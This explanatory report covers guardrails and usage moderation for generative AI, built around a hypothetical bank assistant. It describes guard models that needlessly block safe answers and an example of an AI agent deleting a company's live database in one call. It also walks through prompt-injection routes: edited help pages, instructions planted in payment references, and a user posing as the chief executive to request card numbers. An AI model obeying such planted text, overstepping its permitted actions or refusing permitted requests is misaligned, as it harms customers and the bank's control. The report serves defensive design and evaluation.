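# Guardrails and usage moderation for generative AI services

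## What guardrails are, and how detective controls differ from preventive ones

Guardrails are checks around a generative AI model, a system that produces text, code or images on request. They inspect users' prompts, the model's exchanges with other software and its outputs. When a message breaks a rule, they may block it, alter it, record it or pass it to a member of staff. Usage moderation is the wider work of monitoring how people use the service and acting on abuse, up to closing an account. Both exist because a model's behaviour varies. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns in *The AWS AI Security Framework* that the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one request and an unacceptable one on the next. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a committee sponsored by five accounting, finance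 and auditing associations, advises companies to treat outputs as claims that need validation.

### The parts of a service

A hypothetical retail bank runs a customer assistant that handles 100,000 messages a day. The assistant is built on a large language model that the bank rents from a provider. Training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text, and the bank does not change them.

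Everything else belongs to the bank's own software. It opens each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see, such as to answer only banking questions and give no investment advice. The user message comes next. If a customer asks about overdraft fees, the software searches the bank's fee schedules and terms and adds the relevant passages, called retrieved documents, to the model's input. The model can also request tools, which are functions in other systems. One fetches balances and recent transactions, one freezes a lost card and one sets up a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the bank's software carries it out and returns the result, so the model never accesses an account directly. Finally, the model writes its response, which the software shows to the customer.

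The system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the bank's instructions from anyone else's. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. Oracle, which sells guardrails with its cloud service, points out that a legitimate user can make a legitimate request while a retrieved document contains a hostile instruction.

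### What counts as a guardrail

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a check outside the model's weights that inspects content or actions against a rule and triggers a response. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check in AI agents, uses the word in much the same way, for screens of model inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. NVIDIA defines the term slightly more broadly in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. NVIDIA's "rails" also cover retrieved passages and the inputs and outputs of tools, and a rail may reject content or change it. The most common change is masking, which replaces a sensitive item such as a name with a placeholder and lets the rest through.

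Other companies use the word for almost anything that makes AI safer. IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* describes guardrails that span datasets, models, applications and workflows, and the AWS framework refers to the "built-in guardrails" that come with each model. The bank needs to distinguish these built-in guardrails from its own. A model's developer can train it to decline certain requests, and these trained refusals are useful, but they are part of the model's weights, so the bank cannot set their strictness. They may also change when the provider updates the model or the bank switches to another, while a filter in the bank's own software stays in place.

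The system prompt also falls outside the narrow definition, since it works only if the model complies. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, whose members maintain a catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial firms, warns in *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering* that attackers can often get round such instructions or trick the model into revealing them. *AI Guardrails*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, goes further and argues that guardrails must run outside the model to be reliable, because a user can talk a model out of its instructions but the model cannot override an external filter. This argument is sound, but it does not show that the filter will recognise every harmful sentence a user coaxes out of the model.

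The detector is the part of a guardrail that checks whether content breaks a rule. It can be a list of words, a classifier (a smaller program that learns to sort text into categories) or another language model. A language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe is called a guard model. The detector applies a policy, which is a set of written rules, with examples, about what the service may and may not say or do.

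### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Banks and security teams were classifying their safeguards, which they call controls, long before chatbots. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *security controls* as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. People usually classify controls by when they act. A preventive control makes an unwanted event impossible or less likely before anyone attempts it. A detective control recognises the event as it happens or afterwards, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage once someone or something has recognised the event. AWS's *Enabling AI adoption at scale through enterprise risk management framework* describes the same division as one that financial risk managers already use and finds it still largely valid for generative AI.

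It can be easy to get the timing of a control wrong. The US bank examiners' handbook on information security, FFIEC (2016), gives the example of a bank whose managers designed its systems on the assumption that staff validate wire transfers before the money moves, when in practice staff do so afterwards. The same check would be preventive if done before the transfer, but done afterwards it is detective, so the bank lacks a preventive control it thought it had.

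The word "guardrail" was already used in cloud governance, the practice of keeping a company's many cloud accounts within its rules. AWS's *Controls* defines a control as a means of mitigating or detecting an issue, and a guardrail as the technical implementation of a control. It divides guardrails into preventive and detective ones. A preventive guardrail might block the creation of access keys for an account's most powerful user, while a detective one might look for storage that the public can write to and raise an alert so that somebody can restrict access.

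AWS Control Tower, the service that applies such rules across all of a company's accounts, adds a proactive category. AWS's *Control behavior and guidance* sets the categories out with the status that each control reports:

| Behaviour | What the control does | Possible status |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Disallows actions that would violate a policy | Enforced, or not enabled |
| Detective | Finds resources that violate a policy and raises an alert | Clear, in violation, or not enabled |
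| Proactive | Scans a resource before the system creates it, and stops the creation if it does not comply | Pass, fail, or skip |

A preventive control in this scheme has no "in violation" status, because the forbidden action cannot go through. The proactive control is the most similar to an AI filter, in that software checks something before it is created and blocks it if it fails. But a proactive control can check whether a storage folder is public by reading a setting, while an AI filter may have to assess whether a paragraph about pension funds amounts to investment advice. That is a matter of judgement, and two trained employees may disagree about it.

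### Why sources disagree about AI guardrails

Because guardrails both judge and stop content, the field has not agreed on how to label them. Wiz defines AI guardrails as preventive and reserves "detective" for the logging, monitoring and alerting that catch violations afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, similarly separates monitoring, which produces evidence, from enforcement, which intervenes. It treats output filtering as enforcement. By contrast, *What Are Detective Controls in AI Governance*, a blog post by the vendor hoop.dev, lists validating model outputs among the detective controls, which it says reveal an event but do not stop it.

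FINOS codes the filtering of prompts and responses as preventive, but describes the filters as detecting and blocking. Its *AI Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* has a detective code but covers both preventive and detective measures. In FINOS's list for *AI Governance & Oversight*, role-based access to AI data is coded as preventive and the preservation of access controls from the source data as detective, though both concern who may see which data. Such overlap is not unusual in security. O'Reilly's *Comparing the Classes of Controls*, an extract from an exam guide for practitioners, notes that many controls combine the types.

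The disagreement mostly disappears if a guardrail is treated as two steps instead of being labelled as a whole. First, a detector examines the content and produces a verdict or a score. Then the surrounding software acts on that result. Some products separate the two steps. *PGuard* (2026), a guard model for systems that handle images as well as text, supplies risk scores and leaves the deployer to decide whether to report, interrupt or steer the model. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* similarly advises customers to define what happens when a guardrail is triggered, such as putting a disclaimer before the answer or refusing to show it.

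So the detecting step is always detective. If the software only logs the verdict, as it does in observe-only mode, the guardrail as a whole is detective and the customer still reads the harmful answer. If the same detector, with the same settings, triggers a block, the guardrail becomes preventive in effect. Whether a guardrail is preventive also depends on which event the bank wants to prevent. An output filter that withholds an answer prevents the customer from seeing the text, but not the model from generating it. If the bank shows answers word by word as the model writes them, the software may have to withdraw a sentence that the customer has half read, which makes the response corrective. FINOS describes this arrangement and its brief window of exposure.

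An auditor learns very little from a statement that the bank "has guardrails enabled". The auditor needs to know what the detector flagged and what the software did next.

### The bank's controls

The bank assistant has six main controls.

| Control | How it works | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No access to other customers' accounts | The account tool takes the customer's identity from the login, so the model has no means of asking for anyone else's data | Preventive |
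| System prompt | Instructs the model to keep to banking and give no investment advice | Preventive, but weak |
| Input filter | Scores each message for abuse and prompt injection before the model receives it | Detective step; preventive in effect if it blocks |
| Output filter | Scores each answer for private data, unsuitable content and unsupported claims before the customer sees it | Detective step; preventive in effect if it blocks |
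| Log review | Staff and software search stored conversations for signs of abuse or error | Detective |
| Account suspension | Cuts a customer off from the assistant after confirmed abuse | Corrective |

According to Google's guidance for developers, input filters often target people who are trying to get round the policy, while output classifiers catch harmful text that the model produced without anyone intending it. The bank's output filter includes a grounding check, which tests whether the documents supplied to the model support the answer. For the log review, *Input threats*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends recording the date, user, inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Refusals in the log are also worth reviewing, because FINOS treats signs that the model is resisting a user as a possible symptom of an attack in progress.

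The account restriction is the strongest item in the table because it does not depend on recognising anything. AWS's framework describes a similar case, in which a user slips an instruction into a routine question, claiming to be the chief executive and asking for all credit card numbers. The input filter should catch this. If it fails and the model tries to query the payments database, a permission rule denies the call whatever the message says, because the assistant is authorised to read only the product catalogue.

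### What each kind cannot do

The restriction covers only what its designers foresaw. FFIEC notes that threat modelling, in which a bank lists likely attacks, may not account for attacks that nobody has seen before. Harm can also occur without an attacker. FINOS (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a customer who asks a banking chatbot for the last five transactions and is shown a plausible payment that never took place. A rule about whose account the tool may open would not prevent this error.

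Designers can narrow this gap by reversing the rule, so that the software permits only listed actions and denies everything else by default. It then refuses dangerous actions that nobody anticipated, but also useful ones that nobody listed. FINOS recommends deny-by-default lists for the commands an AI agent may run, but adds that they limit what the agent can execute, not what it can disclose. Detectors are still needed to check what the assistant says.

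Detectors make mistakes, and for some policies a perfect one is impossible in principle. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that answers "block" or "pass". If the model can produce any finite text, then a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given text is forbidden. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard, and a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. A guard for an undecidable policy must err on infinitely many texts, because a programmer could correct any finite number of errors with a table of exceptions, which would make the guard perfect. If it lets no forbidden text through, it must therefore block infinitely many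 permitted texts.

Whether a text contains a phrase from a fixed banned list is decidable, but policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when it runs, are undecidable in the idealised form that the proof treats. Rules about actions are easier to enforce. A monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them can exactly enforce a rule that names the harmful ones. This is a good reason to control payments at the payment tool instead of in the conversation.

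The theorem supports only limited conclusions. It does not establish an error rate, and Amer and colleagues note that exact enforcement remains possible where outputs have a bounded length, as the bank's do. This is of little practical use, since nobody could write out the verdict for every possible answer. The bank's errors have a more ordinary cause. Its policy concerns meaning, but its detectors learned from a limited set of examples that do not cover all the ways customers phrase things. Even the phrase list, which matches its listed phrases perfectly, will block a customer who quotes a fraudster's message to report it.

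Such errors come in two forms. A false alarm is harmless content that the detector flags, and a miss is harmful content that it lets through. Suppose 100 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages are harmful, and the input filter produces these invented counts:

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
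| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get through, 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, 0.1%. Because the base rate is so low, only about one in twelve flagged messages is harmful.

Many detectors return a score, and the guardrail acts when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Some products score severity, which is how bad the content would be if the detector is right, while others score confidence, which is how sure the detector is that the content belongs to a category. For example, a filter may be 95% confident that one message is a mild insult and 40% confident that another is a serious threat. A confidence score is useful only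 to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the detector is right. About four in ten of the messages that the filter marks as 40% likely to be threats should turn out to be threats.

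## Writing the policy: from possible harms to rules that can be tested

The bank can't count a filter's misses and false alarms until it has decided which messages are harmful. It makes that decision in its written policy, before it chooses a detector. Writing the policy takes six steps: list the users and uses, list what could go wrong, rank the harms, write a rule for each harm that matters, attach examples, and name an owner for each rule.

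### Users, uses and harms

The list of users should go beyond the customer the designers had in mind. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) distinguishes typical, malicious and vulnerable users. At the bank, a typical user wants to know a fee, a malicious one wants a convincing letter in the bank's name, and a vulnerable one may be recently bereaved, deep in debt or fifteen years old. The assistant can also harm people who never use it, such as a former partner whose address appears in a customer's payment history. The uses include those the bank planned, such as freezing a card, and those it did not, such as asking where to invest an inheritance.

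Staff can then go through the users and uses together and ask what could go wrong. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the use rather than the model. Its "risk card" describes the use and records the relevant risks from a published list, with the evidence for each.

A language model can draft the list of harms, but it is bad at removing those that don't apply. Tirupathi and colleagues tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 120 synthetic pairs of a use and an unrelated risk, such as unfair discrimination by a car's lane-change system. The model wrongly classed the risk as relevant in 32 cases when the prompt stated that the risk applied, and in 55 when the prompt stated that it did not. Their own tool, which looks for published evidence, made 33 and 11 such errors respectively. With the second wording, however, the tool missed 23 of 200 risks taken from recorded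 incidents, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none. A harm that is missing from the list never gets a rule, so the bank should probably start with a list that is too long and have staff shorten it.

The bank can sort the remaining harms by who or what they affect. Personal harms are injury, distress and the exposure of private data. Financial harms are losses to the customer or the bank. Societal harms affect groups or the public, as when the assistant serves speakers of one language worse than speakers of others. Some events belong in more than one category. For example, a leaked card number exposes private data and may also cost money.

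### Checking against published lists

Two published lists can show the bank what it has overlooked. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the volume known as the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), defines twelve risks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define twelve hazard categories for a safety test run by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Fitting them under the bank's three headings takes some judgement:

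| | NIST | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Data privacy; obscene, degrading or abusive content; human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement) | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; privacy; defamation; sexual content |
| Financial | Intellectual property | Nonviolent crimes (such as fraud and theft); intellectual property; specialised advice (financial, legal, health, election) |
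| Societal | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; information integrity; environmental impacts | Indiscriminate weapons; hate |
| Causes of several harms | Confabulation; information security; value chain and component integration | None |

NIST's list of risks mixes harms with causes. For example, confabulation, its term for false content stated with confidence, causes financial harm when a customer relies on a fee waiver that the model invented. The list has no heading for money that customers lose. It is useful to the bank mainly for items that are easy to forget, such as customers trusting the assistant too much or faults in a supplier's component.

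The AILuminate categories are closer to usable rules, because Ghosh and colleagues describe acceptable and unacceptable answers for each. For example, an answer may describe fraud but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. MLCommons tests only single answers and excludes hazards, such as bias, that need a longer context or repeated interactions. The test also largely leaves out accuracy. Reviewers of financial answers check that advice carries a disclaimer but don't check whether it is true, so a wrong mortgage rate with a disclaimer would pass.

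Neither list has a category for losses to the company running the service, such as refunds after a wrong answer, and neither ranks its items by importance to a bank.

### Ranking the harms

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Many companies apply this idea by scoring each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. The method is quick but misleading at the extremes. A rude reply every day (5 × 1) gets the same score as a death once in ten years (1 × 5), although a death is far more than five times as bad. The likelihood score is also mostly guesswork before launch.

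Reversibility should have its own column. If the assistant misstates a fee, the bank can refund the customer and use the first few complaints to fix the fault. It cannot undo a suicide or take back an address that the assistant has given to a violent ex-partner. Corrective controls are little use against such harms, so the bank has to prevent them, even if they are rare.

The register should also record who bears the harm. A £300 loss is trivial to the bank but may be a customer's rent money. The bank's losses appear in its accounts, while many customers never report theirs, so a ranking based on costs and complaints would give too much weight to the bank's losses. The factors NIST suggests for setting risk tiers include psychological effects, harm to fundamental rights or public safety, and uneven effects on different groups.

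The bank therefore ranks in two passes. Any grave and irreversible harm goes to the top if the assistant could plausibly cause it, however seldom. The plausibility condition matters, because otherwise every catastrophe that somebody can imagine would crowd out the rest. The bank then orders the other harms by severity and frequency, and moves a harm up if it falls on people who cannot easily absorb it. With invented estimates, part of the register looks like this:

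| Rank | Harm | Kind | Severity | Frequency | Reversible? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encouraging a customer who writes about suicide | Personal | Grave | Under once a year | No | Customer and family |
| 2 | Revealing a customer's address to an abuser | Personal | Grave | Under once a year | No | Customer |
| 3 | Advising a customer to buy an unsuitable investment | Financial | Serious | Weekly | Partly, by compensation | Customer, then bank |
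| 4 | Drafting a scam letter in the bank's name | Societal | Serious | Monthly | Partly | The public |
| 5 | Giving worse answers in some languages | Societal | Moderate | Daily | Partly | Some customer groups |
| 6 | Misstating a small fee | Financial | Mild | Daily | Yes, by refund | Customer, then bank |

The wrong fee ranks last, even though it happens hundreds of times as often as either of the top two harms. NIST recommends keeping such a ranking up to date, and the bank should replace its guesses with counts once it has them.

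### What makes a rule testable

A rule is testable if people who apply it separately reach the same verdicts. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, needed such rules to train a small model that labels content. Each of their policies has a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They contrast a vague ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence, which defines violence and lists the groups. They also avoid criteria that a reader cannot judge from the text alone, such as whether a claim is true. The bank cannot avoid such criteria entirely, because its register includes misstated fees, but it can give reviewers the fee schedule to check against.

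Suppose the bank's first attempt at a rule for the third harm is "Do not give financial advice". Two reviewers independently apply it to the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Reviewer B forbids | Reviewer B permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A forbids | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer A permits | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 80 answers, but they would agree on many even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

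κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer forbids 40% of answers, so by chance both would forbid 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of them and both would permit 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance, so the reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

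There is no universal pass mark. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a different measure, F1, and require at least 0.9. For two reviewers, F1 is twice the number of items both forbid, divided by the number the first forbids plus the number the second forbids. The vague rule scores 60 / 80, or 0.75, so it would fail their test.

Reviewers agree more when the question is simple. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of reviewers reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on a clear yes-or-no question, but only 0.08 to 0.25 on a score that covered five aspects of a request's intent. Agreement can still be high with more than two labels. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two reviewers chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels.

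Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. The two reviewers in *SameFact* (2026) agreed on 96% of their judgements, yet kappa was low or zero on several questions because almost everything passed. The bank would have this problem if it drew its test messages at random, since only one in a thousand is harmful. It should include many borderline messages, which also reveal a rule's weaknesses, and report the percentage agreement alongside kappa. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two reviewers of social media posts never disagreed about the safe set, but disagreed 120 times about posts that came close to moderation.

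When reviewers disagree, the remedy depends on the cause, which a majority vote would hide. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. A reviewer who misunderstands the task, for instance by marking an answer unsafe because the user's question was unsafe, needs better training. If the policy is ambiguous, its author should rewrite it. If the reviewers hold different values, the remedy is to deliberate about whose view the policy should follow.

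The bank can look for ambiguity before it involves many reviewers. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then had an automated labeller apply both versions to the same content. They read only the items whose labels differed, clarified the policy and repeated the process until F1 exceeded 0.9. This method finds ambiguous wording, but it doesn't detect clear rules that forbid the wrong thing.

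### The investment advice rule in full

After several rounds, the bank's entry might read as follows. The legal definition of advice varies by country, so the bank's lawyers would have to approve the wording.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | No personalised investment advice |
| Harm | A customer loses money on an investment that does not suit them |
| Definitions | An investment is a share, bond, fund, pension or cryptoasset. An answer *steers* if it favours or discourages buying, selling, keeping or switching an investment. It is *personal* if it uses or fits a circumstance of this customer that appears in the conversation or the account data. |
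| Forbidden | Any answer that both steers and is personal, with or without a disclaimer |
| Permitted | Any other answer, including general explanations, facts about the customer's own holdings and referrals to a human adviser |
| Reviewers see | The answer, the conversation before it and any account data that the assistant looked up |
| Owner | Head of investment compliance, who reviews the rule every six months and before each new investment product |

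The examples show how the two definitions combine:

| Situation | Assistant's answer | Steers? | Personal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks how people reduce risk | "Spreading money across many companies limits the damage if one fails." | Yes | No | Permitted |
| Customer asks how their fund did | "Your fund fell by 4% last year." | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Customer asks whether to buy a share | "I can't advise on that, but I can book you a meeting with an adviser." | No | No | Permitted |
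| Customer gives their age and savings | "At 35 you can take risks, so put most of it into shares." | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Customer asks for their balance | "You have £8,000 to spare. Our Growth Fund would be a good home for it." | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Customer is worried about their pension | "I may be wrong, so ask a professional, but with your pension falling I would sell." | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
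| Borderline: customer who retires next year asks about buying shares | "People who need their money soon often keep it in cash." | Yes | Yes, it fits the stated plan | Forbidden |
| Borderline: customer asks which of their two funds is cheaper | "Fund A charges 0.2% a year and Fund B charges 0.75%." | No | Yes | Permitted |

The rule "Do not give financial advice" is too vague because reviewers could reasonably disagree about what it forbids. A cautious reviewer might forbid the general remark about spreading money, while a lenient one might allow the Growth Fund answer as product information. The bank also couldn't use the rule to tell whether a detector that allowed the Growth Fund answer had made an error.

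The pension answer shows why the bank cannot simply adopt a published standard. Ghosh and colleagues would accept the answer because it includes a warning that it may be wrong and refers the customer to a professional. But they expect some providers to be stricter than their baseline, and a bank that sells investments has good reason to be. The retirement answer raises a practical problem because a detector that receives the answer without the customer's question cannot identify it as personal.

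The rule applies only to what the assistant says. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a banking application that blocks both requests for illegal investment advice and answers that provide it. Blocking every request for advice would be simpler, but it would turn away customers whom the assistant could refer to an adviser.

The two yes-or-no columns make the rule easier to change. If the bank's lawyers later decide to forbid all steering, the bank can change one line of the rule and keep the labels its reviewers have already assigned. The AILuminate standard, now at version 1.4, makes a similar separation. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), reviewers use one document to score answers and another determines which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can revise each independently.

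The owner would make that decision and settle any dispute that better wording cannot. For example, one reviewer may think that the retirement answer is harmless common sense and that customers who cannot afford an adviser deserve to hear it, while another may think that a bank with funds to sell should stay silent. The owner should add the ruling to the borderline examples so that the next reviewer does not have to guess.

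## Where to place the checks along the path of a request

A detector can check only the text it receives, and that text depends on where the detector runs. It can run at seven places along the path of a request to the bank's assistant. Microsoft calls these places intervention points.

### One message, seven places to check

Suppose a bank customer types, "I don't recognise a £420 payment to Harlow Travel. Can you get it back?" The first check can run on this message before the model receives it. The customer's words are still separate from the system prompt and the documents, so the software can attribute anything suspicious to the customer. It can also mask a card number the customer has pasted in. Without an input check, that number goes to the model's provider, and the bank pays to process abusive messages that it could have stopped.

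Next, the software retrieves the bank's procedure for disputed payments. A check here covers text that nobody typed into the conversation, such as a help page that an outsider has edited. The input filter never receives that page, so without this check, an instruction hidden in the page reaches the model unexamined.

Many models then write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Checking the trace may reveal why the model is about to do something, for instance that it plans to open a dispute because of a sentence in a help page. The bank can probably do without this check more easily than the others, because harmful text in the trace does little damage by itself if customers never see it and the bank checks both the actions and the answer. If the bank displays the trace, the trace needs the same checks as an answer.

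The model now requests one tool call to list recent transactions and another to open a dispute. Each request specifies the exact action, account and amount before anything has happened. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's live database in a single call, which is why companies check actions before they run. If the bank omits this check, later checks can only detect the loss after the money has gone.

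The transaction list includes the references that other people wrote on their payments to the customer. A fraudster could send the customer a penny and write an instruction to the assistant in the reference. Only a check on tool responses can catch that text before the model reads it.

Finally, the model writes, "I've opened a dispute, and you'll have your £420 back by Friday." The customer's message and the tool calls were harmless, but the bank's procedure does not promise a refund, so without a further check the customer would rely on a false promise. The grounding check in the output filter can catch this because it compares the finished answer with its sources. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents, offers a version that collects these sources from the conversation, including tool outputs.

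The account's history can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. This customer may have disputed eleven payments in six weeks, each time politely and plausibly. Another may have assembled a scam letter by asking for one innocent-looking paragraph at a time. The other six checks could let every one of these messages through.

### What the checks add to the wait

| Position | What the customer waits for | How the bank can shorten the wait |
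|---|---|---|
| User input | The whole check, before the model starts | Run the check and the model at the same time, holding back the answer and any tool calls until the verdict |
| Retrieved document | A check on each passage | Check the bank's own documents when staff add them to the store |
| Reasoning | A check on text that may be longer than the answer | Run the check while the model continues |
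| Tool call | A check on each action, often several in a row | Use fixed rules where possible, such as a payment limit |
| Tool response | A check on each response | Check only the fields that outsiders can write in |
| Final output | The whole answer and then the check | Check the answer in pieces as the model writes it |
| Account history | Nothing | None needed, but the check may come after the harm |

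If the input check runs alongside the model and flags the message, the bank has already paid for an answer that it throws away.

The choice of detector affects the wait at least as much as where it is placed. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) timed five guardrails for models that handle images as well as text, and their average decision times ranged from 0.003 to 3.7 seconds. Six checks in sequence would add 1.2 seconds at 0.2 seconds each, which customers might tolerate, but more than 22 seconds at 3.7 seconds each.

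### Input checks against output checks

When the bank blocks a message at the input, it uses no model computation. But an input check has to infer intent from the customer's words, and a customer who asks how fraudsters persuade people to hand over their passcodes may be worried, curious or planning a fraud. An output check can examine the answer itself and distinguish a list of warning signs, which is harmless whoever asked for it, from a harmful script for the fraudster's phone call.

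Li and Zhan measured how much needless blocking comes from judging the request alone. They point out that models already decline many harmful requests or answer them with a warning, so an input guardrail often blocks an exchange that would have ended safely. Their alternative, OutGuard, reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces each word, and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. They trained it on answers that five language models had labelled by majority vote. They then compared it with four older guardrails on two models, using everyday questions about images and harmful requests:

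| Guardrail | Safe answers blocked | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three older guardrails that judge the input | 62.3–100% | 0–6.3% |
| ProGuard, an older output check | 64.8–68.6% | 18.7–19.6% |
| LoD, one of the three input guardrails, retrained on OutGuard's labels | 11.2–13.0% | 0.3–9.5% |
| OutGuard | 6.3–7.5% | 1.2–5.5% |

These results favour judging the answer, but they don't show that moving a check to the output is enough. ProGuard examines the finished answer, yet it still blocked about two thirds of the safe answers. Retraining LoD to predict harmful answers instead of harmful requests removed most of its needless blocking, so what a detector is trained to predict seems to matter more than where it is placed.

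The scoring also favours OutGuard because it counts an error when an input guardrail blocks a harmful request that the model would have declined anyway, even though the user gets a refusal either way. Harmless questions that sound harmful are a fairer test. OutGuard blocked 58% to 63% of these, while the others blocked 71% to 100%. OutGuard also blocked 21% to 26% of safe answers on data unlike its training set.

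The bank cannot install OutGuard, because it rents its model and has no access to the hidden states. It can still apply the principle by having a separate guard model judge the answer together with the question. The input check can then focus on problems that are clear from the words alone, such as a pasted card number, and leave ambiguous topics to the output check.

### How accurate guard models are at each stage

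*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models judge prompts, reasoning and responses equally well. It used 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections, and 57% of the prompts were unsafe. Four reasoning models answered them. Two had ordinary safety training, and the other two were copies whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed to produce plenty of harmful answers. This produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Three larger models labelled each part by majority vote, and people relabelled the cases where those models could not quote evidence for their verdict.

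Wu and colleagues then ran 18 guard models on the material. The table gives the average F1, which the bank also used for its two reviewers. Here, F1 compares each guard model's verdicts with the labels. The table also gives the error rates of the guard model with the best balance at each stage.

| Text judged | Average F1 of 18 models | Best-balanced model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
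| Prompt | 0.76 | PolyGuard-8B | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| Response | 0.71 | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.60% | 14.76% |

Fourteen of the 18 guard models did best on prompts and worst on reasoning, perhaps because most such models are trained only on prompts and final responses. Many also made one type of error much more often than the other. Google's ShieldGemma models flagged harmless texts far more often than they missed harmful ones, while Meta's LlamaGuard 4 did the opposite.

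Guard models judge prompts best, but that alone does not justify the bank relying on input checks, because a correct verdict on a prompt shows that the request was harmful, not what the model did with it. In response to one prompt about how to get mace past airport security, the model's reasoning described ways to hide the mace, but its answer was a refusal. A check on the reasoning would correctly flag that text, but if the software then ended the conversation, the user would not receive the refusal, which was a good response.

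In one false alarm, OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice and flagged the question, the reasoning and the answer. The bank's rule permits such overviews. Staff who review flagged answers can't rely on a guard model to show them the offending sentence. Three families of guard model in the test explain their verdicts, but the best score for overlap between the explanation and the labelled evidence was 0.15 out of 1.

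The false-alarm rates in *TRACE* are probably higher than they would be for ordinary banking questions, because its safe responses include refusals of harmful requests, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful answers. *PGuard* reports that YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged only 2.16% of responses in harmless traffic.

### Answers that appear before they are finished

Most assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. An output check must either delay the text or judge an incomplete answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, an undated documentation page, describes both options. In the default, synchronous mode, the software holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has checked it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background, so the customer may read something unsuitable before the guardrail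 blocks the rest. Asynchronous mode does not support masking of details such as names or numbers, which would be of little use once the customer had read them.

Chunk size matters too. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, also undated, sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. A larger interval means fewer checks but longer pauses. One of the bank's forbidden answers was "You have £8,000 to spare. Our Growth Fund would be a good home for it." Its first 50 characters end at "would be". The balance and the product name would be in the first chunk and the recommendation in the next, so a detector that received each chunk alone could miss that the answer recommends the fund. The bank should therefore give the detector the question and all the text so far at each check.

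*PGuard* checks more often and with less computation by working inside the model that writes the answer. It reads the model's internal state at each token, a word or part of a word, and can produce a new risk score each time. In most tests, it scored every tenth token. It reduced the output speed of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.82% to 2.26%, whereas running a second large guard model raised the cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times the original.

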